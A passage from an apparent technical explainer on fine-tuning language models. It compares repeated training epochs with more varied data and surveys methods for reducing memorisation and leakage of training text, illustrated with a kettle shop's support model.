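The best evidence for repetition comes from teaching models to reason at length. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned three models on worked solutions and other chain-of-thought responses, many of them thousands of tokens long. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and varied how many different examples the model saw. The table shows average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

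| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo 3 7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher, depending on the benchmark, after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. Its accuracy hardly changed between 16 and 128 epochs. Qwen3 4B was much more sensitive to the number of epochs. Its accuracy peaked at 29.1% after eight epochs, but most of that gain was gone by 128.

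The comparison does not seem biased towards repetition, because the researchers chose each model's learning rate by how well it worked for a single epoch on the full dataset, then used it for every run. They used one random seed throughout, and each AIME paper has only 30 problems, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the difference between one epoch and eight is large in all three models.

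Other work on reasoning also finds that the number of examples matters less than one might expect. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an extreme case in which ten examples were enough, and others in which more data made the model worse. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a similar experiment on a larger model, Qwen3 14B, with 640 updates in every run:

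| Different examples | Epochs | Examples per update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | Worst |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | Much better |
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | Best |

With the same amount of training, repeating 2,500 examples was better than seeing 20,000 once. Repeating all 20,000 was better still, though that run processed eight times as many examples in total. Kopiczko and colleagues likewise found that when the solutions came from a capable teacher, more examples improved the results for a given number of epochs. Repetition is therefore better than variety only when there isn't enough compute for both, and more examples may still help when there is enough for several epochs.

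### Learning to finish an answer

Much of the benefit of repetition came from something simple. After one epoch, Olmo 3 7B often failed to finish its answers. It kept reasoning until it reached the limit of 30,000 tokens, and an answer that never arrives counts as wrong. Accuracy can be split into two parts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of answers finished} \times \text{accuracy of finished answers}$$

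The results for GPQA, with four attempts at each of 198 questions, were as follows.

| Epochs | Finished | Correct, of those finished | Correct, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 43.0% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.6% | 40.0% |

Overall accuracy tripled, but finished answers were no more likely to be correct. This does not prove that the model's reasoning stayed the same, because the one-epoch model may have finished mostly the easier questions. Forcing each model to choose an answer when it reached the limit would be a better test.

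It is unclear why repetition teaches a model to finish its answers. Each run had 51,200 updates with one complete response per update, so the one-epoch model was trained on as many endings as the others. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause open, but they found that the model's predictions became more confident with more epochs. One possible explanation is that an uncertain model drifts away from the kind of text it was trained on and never reaches a point where ending the answer is likely.

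Another of their experiments suggests that the model learned how to approach problems more than it learned the content of the solutions. They trained Olmo 3 7B on solutions that ended in the wrong answer and compared it with a model trained on correct ones. After 16 epochs, the model trained on wrong solutions scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% for the other. It scored 40.0% against 37.3% on one AIME exam and 33.3% against 34.2% on the other. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems and may contain plenty of sound reasoning, so this doesn't mean that errors are harmless, and it would still be a bad idea for the kettle shop to train on replies that misstate its guarantee.

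The shop will probably also benefit less from repetition in general, because its replies are about 24 tokens long and a model that can already hold a conversation has little left to learn about how to end a reply.

### Why token accuracy does not measure recitation

Kopiczko and colleagues say that the gains level off once the model reaches "full memorization", and they suggest using this point to decide when to stop training. They measure memorisation by token accuracy, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. For Olmo 3 7B, token accuracy was 75.7% after one epoch, 92.2% after eight, 98.0% after 16 and 100.0% after 32.

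These numbers are not extraction rates. The 75.7% after a single epoch mostly reflects how predictable the text is. At 98% accuracy, a response of 5,000 tokens still has about 100 positions where the model's top choice is wrong, and any of them could stop the model from reciting the response verbatim.

If token accuracy on a response is exactly 100%, greedy decoding from the training prompt will reproduce the whole response. But the published figure is a rounded average over 200 training responses. A true value of 99.95% would appear as 100.0%, yet it would mean two or three errors in a typical response of 5,000 tokens. The models trained for 32 epochs or more could probably reproduce long stretches of their training data, but measuring how much would require an extraction test.

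Token accuracy also doesn't show whether memorisation has started to do harm. After 32 epochs, both Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B had a token accuracy of 100.0%. Olmo was at its plateau, but Qwen3 4B was already well below its best result. It had reached that result at a token accuracy of 96.1%, so waiting for 100% would have meant training it for too long.

Some direct evidence about recitation comes from a different kind of repeated training. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models for 20 epochs on 2,000 passages of fiction, until the training loss was close to zero. They then had the models continue other texts with greedy decoding, which often makes an untuned model repeat itself. People judged the continuations from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to be at least as good as the original text about 5% of the time before this training and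 34% after it.

Fewer than 2% of the outputs shared more than ten consecutive tokens with the training passages, although the longest match was 40 tokens. When Carlsson and colleagues blocked the models from copying longer sequences, people liked the results about as much. So a model can fit its training text almost perfectly and still write new text when the prompt is new. The test does not show what a model would do if given the opening of a training passage. The models also copied more when continuing fiction, the type of text they had trained on, so a support model may copy more if its customers keep asking similar questions.

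### What reconciles the two cases

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Amin and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues mainly used loss, whereas Kopiczko and colleagues used accuracy. In the repetition experiments, the loss on held-out examples rose substantially with more epochs even as accuracy improved, so repetition would have looked harmful if judged by loss. Using two responses per prompt reduced the loss on programming problems by a tenth without making a single attempt more likely to succeed. Overconfidence raises the loss but makes no difference to a customer who receives one good reply.

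*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same split on practical tasks much closer to the kettle shop's, including customer support, using Qwen3 models of various sizes. Loss on held-out examples was lowest after about two epochs and then rose, while a judge's scores for the models' answers on the trained task held steady. On this evidence, training for longer would improve the shop's results on its own task very little.

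Longer training also made the model worse at following instructions, which the task score did not show. Qwen3 8B scored 0.73 on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions, after two epochs on support data and 0.34 after eight. LoRA did not prevent the decline. The paper favours fresh examples over more passes through the old ones. Kopiczko and colleagues found less forgetting with repetition than with more data, but they tested it with MMLU, comparing the probabilities that the model gave to a set of possible answers. A model can do as well as before on that test and still stop following instructions.

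The experiments also differ in what they repeat. In Amin and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on one response per prompt saw each prompt as often as a model trained on 16. Their results therefore favour varied responses over repeated ones, but do not show that new prompts are better than repeated ones. In the reasoning experiments, the prompt and its response were repeated together. Neither study included a model trained on 400 problems with 128 different solutions to each, which would show whether the model benefits from seeing the same problems again or from seeing the same text again.

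Whether variety or repetition helps more probably depends mostly on what the model has to learn. Repetition worked well for a format that was the same in every example, long reasoning followed by an answer, which the model could learn even from wrong solutions. It worked badly when the model had to use details that differ between inputs. If every Sokoban prompt has the same four move names, the model can fit the examples without using the names in the prompt, however many passes it trains for. Facts fall in between, since the model needs enough exposure to store them and enough variety to use them elsewhere.

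Smaller models may tolerate less repetition. Qwen3 4B peaked at eight epochs and Qwen3 8B at 16, and the 4B model reached a high token accuracy sooner. But the 4B model's learning rate was also 50% higher, so size may not be the only cause. The number of epochs that works for one model is therefore only a starting point for choosing the number for another.

Real examples are also a better source of variety than generated ones. In Piedboeuf and Langlais's classification experiments, new real examples raised the average score far more than paraphrases did, and Zhu and colleagues found real data better at every level of diversity. This does not explain why repetition beat variety in reasoning, because models wrote the solutions on both sides of that comparison. A new example seems to help more if it covers a situation that the old ones lack and resembles what the model will meet in use. For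 the kettle shop, a real message about a lid that cracked after three months is better on both counts than a fifth rewording of the complaint about a lid that arrived cracked.

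## Other ways to reduce memorisation

Removing repeated examples before training takes the fewest resources of the alternatives to augmentation, and it can work better than any later step. Changes to the training loss can cut recitation by more than half, but they reduce task performance somewhat. Methods for reducing memorisation in an already trained model are less reliable, especially when a text appeared many times in the training data.

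### Removing duplicates

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) shows how much duplicates matter in fine-tuning. The researchers invented 100 customer records, each with an email address, a phone number and an account ID, and mixed them with 1,000 maths problems. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the mixture for six epochs with LoRA, then prompted it for each record with the training prompt.

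| Copies of each record | Records recovered in full | Email addresses recovered | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 77% | 86% | 61.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |

The single-copy model trained on each record six times but reproduced none of them in full. Reducing the copies of each record from eight to one therefore removed almost all of the leakage, with no clear loss of accuracy.

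Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies require a rule. Borkar and colleagues split each text into overlapping five-token sequences and treat two texts as near-duplicates if their sets of sequences, A and B, have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

That threshold suits their 128-token texts but is too strict for short replies. The kettle shop's 24-token lid reply contains 20 five-token sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 15 of 25 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.6. Both replies would stay in the dataset even though they differ by one word. To catch replies with two changed words, the shop would need a threshold of about 0.3, and it should compare the replies separately from the prompts.

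Deleting a training example because its reply is a duplicate also deletes its prompt. If twelve customers each described a cracked lid differently and got the same answer, the shop may prefer to keep several of the messages and write a new reply to each.

### Removing the examples a model is likely to memorise

Borkar and colleagues also tried to reduce memorisation with their predictor, which ranks texts by risk from measurements of the base model. They removed the highest-risk sequences from each dataset and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B again on the rest. The table shows the share of sequences memorised.

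| Training text | All data | Random 10% removed | Top 1% removed | Top 5% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 3.04% | 2.02% | 1.87% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87% | 4.54% | 4.32% | 3.55% | 2.90% |
| Mathematics | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.45% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| Books | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0.003% | 0% | 0% |
| Web pages | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The effect on quality was small. Removing the top 10% raised perplexity on held-out text of the same kind by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on five general benchmarks changed by at most 1.7 points in either direction. Most of these results come from one training run per setting, though three runs on code gave closely matching results.

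The code result is weaker than the predictor's accuracy would suggest. In a separate sample, the top 10% contained 86% of the code sequences that the model memorised. If filtering had only removed those sequences, the rate would have fallen to about 0.6%, but it fell only to 1.87%, so the model may have memorised other sequences in their place. For conversations, the same calculation predicts 3.4%, but the actual rate was 2.90%. Removing some conversations may have made the model less likely to memorise similar ones that stayed in. The comparison mixes two samples, so it is only suggestive.

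Deleting 50 of the shop's 500 replies could also do more harm than deleting 100,000 of a million sequences, because some of the 50 may be the only examples of how to handle a particular fault. The shop could rewrite the flagged replies instead. It also may not need the full predictor, which requires results from an earlier fine-tuning run. For conversations, the 1% of sequences that the predictor ranked riskiest contained 9.0% of the memorised ones, compared with 7.7% when Borkar and colleagues ranked sequences by the base model's perplexity alone.

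### Stopping early

Once training starts, the simplest option is to stop before the model has memorised much. Slack and Al Moubayed measure the average n-gram overlap between the model's outputs and the training text after each epoch, and stop when it passes 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. They chose 20 by trying several thresholds. The shop would have to check that value on its own data, because stock phrases could bring even the untuned model's score close to 20.

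Early stopping requires no change to the loss, but it ends training on every example at the same time. When the average reaches 20, the model may already reproduce some replies verbatim and may still need more training on others.

### Penalising phrases the model has become too sure of

Slack and Al Moubayed also built n-gram overlap into training. They add a penalty to the usual language-modelling loss:

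$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \sum_{g} \left[\max\{0,\; p_\theta(g) - p_{\theta_0}(g) - \tau\}\right]^2$$

Here θ stands for the weights during fine-tuning and θ₀ for the original weights. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Take a short sequence g from the training text, such as "within 14 days of".
2. Multiply together the probabilities that the model being tuned gives to its tokens. If each is 0.9, the result is 0.66.
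3. Do the same with the original model. If each is 0.3, the result is 0.01.
4. Subtract the original model's figure and a margin τ. With τ = 0.1, this leaves 0.55. A negative result counts as zero.
5. Square the result, which gives 0.30 here, so that large increases in confidence cost much more than small ones.
6. Add up the results for all the sequences, multiply by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, and add this to the loss.

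Phrases that the original model already expected incur little penalty, so the fine-tuned model can keep using ordinary polite wording. However, too large a margin can miss memorised sequences. If every token in a four-token sequence has a probability of 0.55, the sequence has a probability of only 0.09. A margin of 0.1 would not penalise it, although greedy decoding would recite it.

The method needs probabilities from the original model as well as the tuned one, which Slack and Al Moubayed give as its main drawback. This is manageable for a small dataset. The original weights and the training text do not change, so the shop could compute the original model's probabilities once and store them. A bigger problem is that the penalty also applies to wording the shop wants reproduced exactly, such as its returns address, so the shop would have to exempt that text.

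The next table gives average results for two models. The performance gap is how far a score falls below the best one achieved without mitigation. It averages measures as different as accuracy, ROUGE and a judge's preferences, so it is only a rough guide.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B: memorised | Pythia 2.8B: performance gap | Llama 3 8B: memorised | Llama 3 8B: performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | – | 18.0% | – |
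| Early stopping | 5.5% | 7.4% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| N-gram penalty | 3.7% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| Goldfish loss | 4.3% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 5.5% |

The penalty cut memorisation by about 70% compared with no mitigation. Compared with early stopping, it cut memorisation by 34% on average and by up to 40%, which is the paper's headline figure.

These results need replication because they vary less than results from separate training runs on such different data normally would. Early stopping left about 45% of the original memorisation in all 18 combinations of model and task type, and the n-gram penalty left about 30% in nearly all of them.

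### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Goldfish loss, the last method in that table, is an earlier idea from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (Hans et al., 2025). It leaves a random subset of tokens out of the loss. The model still receives those tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them, so it has to guess them when generating the passage. The paper reports much less extractable text from Llama 2 models with billions of parameters, and little or no effect on benchmarks.

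Goldfish loss uses a fixed rule based on the preceding tokens to choose which tokens to leave out, so the same ones are left out each time a passage is repeated. *Reducing Memorization in LLMs* explains that if the choice were random each time, a model that sees a passage many times could still learn all of it, because a token left out on one pass would be included on another.

How well Goldfish loss protects a text depends on how hard the gaps are to guess. If the lid reply has six gaps and the model guesses each correctly 70% of the time, it gets the whole reply right about 12% of the time. If it guesses each correctly 95% of the time, that rises to about 74%. Standard support wording is easy to guess, so Goldfish loss may protect it less than it protects a novel.

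NEFTune, another earlier method, adds random noise to the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) during fine-tuning, so the model never trains on exactly the same input twice. Slack and Al Moubayed mention it as a way to reduce memorisation but don't compare it with Goldfish loss or the n-gram penalty.

When only a private detail in the reply needs protecting, it makes more sense to choose the omitted tokens deliberately. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, found that leaving sensitive tokens out of the loss was highly effective at keeping models from memorising them. In "We've posted your new lid and it should arrive on Tuesday", the shop would leave "Tuesday" out of the loss. The model would then not be trained to choose a day, so the prompt would have to supply the day when the model is used.

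*Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) compares masking email addresses with deleting examples that contain a repeated address. On a collection of company emails, masking reduced address extraction by 81% compared with ordinary fine-tuning and raised perplexity by 5.7%. Masking balanced privacy and performance better than deletion did, but took more preprocessing time.

### Training the model to prefer a paraphrase

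If a finished model already recites text, its developers can train it to prefer a different wording. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, did this for text memorised in pretraining. They gave each model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it continued most accurately. A larger model paraphrased each one. They then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, whose loss for one pair is

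$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{paraphrase})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{paraphrase})} - \beta \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\text{original})}{p_{\text{old}}(\text{original})}\right)$$

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more probable than it was before this training, relative to the original passage.

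As a control, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the paraphrases in the ordinary way. This control is the closest of these experiments to data augmentation. The columns for web and book text show how often the model's continuation closely matched the original.

| Training | Web text | Book text | Maths accuracy | Famous works recalled on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 15.6% | 58.0% | 26.5% |
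| Ordinary training on paraphrases | 31.9% | 11.8% | 52.5% | 20.0% |
| ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 53.5% | 1.5% |

Ordinary training on paraphrases made little difference to text that the model had already memorised, but paraphrased replies might help the kettle shop more. The web passages had no prompts, so training on a paraphrase with a new opening need not change what the model writes after the original opening. In supervised fine-tuning, the original reply and its paraphrases follow the same or a similar prompt, so they compete for probability from the first token.

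ParaPO almost eliminated the model's ability to quote famous works on request. It also lowered the instruction-following score of Tulu 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model, from 78.2 to 74.3. Mixing in general preference data restored the score to 78.2 and kept most of the reduction in copying from web text.

With random web passages instead of memorised ones, the rate for book text fell only to 12.6%. The shop should therefore run an extraction test first and build its pairs from the replies that the model reproduces verbatim.

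### Removing memorised text from the weights

Some methods look for the weights responsible for a memorised text and set them to zero. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation using TinyMem, a set of very small GPT-2-style models. They planted altered sequences in the training data so that they knew what each model should not reproduce.

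Their best method, BalancedSubnet, searches for weights that the model needs for the planted text but not for other text. In a four-layer language model trained on Wikipedia, it reduced recitation of randomly altered sequences from 13.1% to zero, while perplexity rose only from 56.9 to 57.2. Further training on the unaltered data also brought recitation to zero and improved perplexity to 51.7, but took about an hour instead of a minute and a half. Three other methods were applied during the original training. In this test, recitation barely changed with one and was higher with another (16.5%), while the third left the model unable to predict ordinary text.

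BalancedSubnet did not transfer reliably to larger models. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on text that Pythia models had memorised in pretraining, recitation fell from 52.9% to 5.9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but perplexity rose from 21.8 to 31.5. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, recitation fell only from 89.3% to 86.7%. They then tested it on fine-tuned models, counting only settings that kept at least 90% of original performance. On dialogue data, it cut recitation by 35% in Llama 3.2 1B and by 1% in Qwen3 0.6B.

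### Suppressing recitation as the model writes

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Gated Subspace Steering, leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal state while it generates text. To set it up, they compare the tuned model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the same text. Tokens that the tuned model predicts much better are possible signs of memorisation. From the internal states at those tokens, they calculate a direction u for detecting recitation and a direction v for correcting it. In its basic form, the method then changes the state h at each token to

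$$h' = \begin{cases} h - \beta\,(u^\top h)\,v & \text{if } |u^\top h| > \varepsilon \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ε is the detection threshold and β the strength of the correction.

Under the same 90% limit, this cut recitation on dialogue by 48% in Llama 3.2 1B and 51% in Qwen3 0.6B, and on maths problems by 34% and 35% respectively. Several methods that retrain the model to forget chosen examples cut recitation more on dialogue, by up to 96%, but most had little effect on maths problems.

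The method failed on the invented customer records when the training data contained eight copies of each. These results use a variant of the correction.

| Copies | Correction | Full records recovered | Email addresses recovered | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 77% | 86% | 61.0% |
| 3 | Weaker | 59% | 73% | 55.0% |
| 3 | Stronger | 1% | 4% | 22.0% |
| 8 | None | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |
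| 8 | Weaker | 100% | 100% | 58.7% |
| 8 | Stronger | 84% | 100% | 47.3% |

With three copies, the stronger correction stopped nearly all the leakage but reduced the model's maths accuracy by almost two thirds. With eight copies, the model still output every email address. Removing the duplicates before training would have been much more effective.

Suppression can also replace exact recitation with close paraphrase. In Pythia 2.8B, a weak correction reduced exact matches from 54% to 25% of outputs, but the share of outputs with very similar meaning but different wording rose from 31% to 36%. The weights also still contain the text, and anyone with a copy of the model can switch the correction off.

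### Combining these methods with augmentation

Removing duplicates is the easiest method to combine with augmentation. The shop can do it before generating paraphrases, to avoid multiplying replies that are already too common, and again afterwards, to discard paraphrases too close to their originals. It can also use a risk ranking to decide which replies to paraphrase or replace first.

Paraphrasing repeats private details, such as "Tuesday", in every version of a reply. Leaving those details out of the loss addresses this weakness, but the shop would have to mask the word in every version. Goldfish loss would not do this reliably, because it chooses which tokens to leave out based on the preceding words, and paraphrasing changes those. If it leaves out a quarter of tokens and the choices are independent, the chance that it leaves out "Tuesday" in all five versions is about one in 1,000.

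The n-gram penalty should also work well with paraphrases, since it discourages overconfidence in phrases that the versions of a reply still share. For early stopping, the overlap score should cover the paraphrases as well as the original replies.

For preference training, the shop could reuse its paraphrases as the preferred answers, though the model might then recite those instead.

We do not know how well any of these combinations works. Slack and Al Moubayed, Borkar and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all tested their methods without adding paraphrases to the training data. Chen and colleagues compared preference training with ordinary training on paraphrases, but did not combine the two.

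The reductions below come from different tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Method | What it needs | Reported reduction in memorisation | Effect on quality | Smallest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | A similarity search | Full records recovered: 100% with eight copies, 0% with one | Maths accuracy 60.0% and 59.7% | Qwen2.5 7B |
| Removing the riskiest 10% of examples | Base-model measurements and one earlier fine-tuning run | 40% for conversations, 50% for code, nearly all for other text | Perplexity up by at most 1.6% | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
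| Early stopping | An overlap test after each epoch | 12.2% to 5.5% | 7.4% performance gap | Pythia 2.8B |
| N-gram penalty | Probabilities from the original model | 12.2% to 3.7% | 5.3% performance gap | Pythia 2.8B |
| Goldfish loss | A change to the loss | 12.2% to 4.3% | 5.1% performance gap | Pythia 2.8B |
| ParaPO | Memorised passages and paraphrases of them | Book text: 15.6% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B | Maths accuracy down from 58.0% to 53.5% | Qwen2.5 7B |
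| BalancedSubnet | A list of memorised texts | 13.1% to 0% | Perplexity up from 56.9 to 57.2 | Four-layer model |
| Gated Subspace Steering | A reference model and access to internal states | 34% to 51% in fine-tuned models | At least 90% of performance kept | Four-layer model (fine-tuned: Qwen3 0.6B) |
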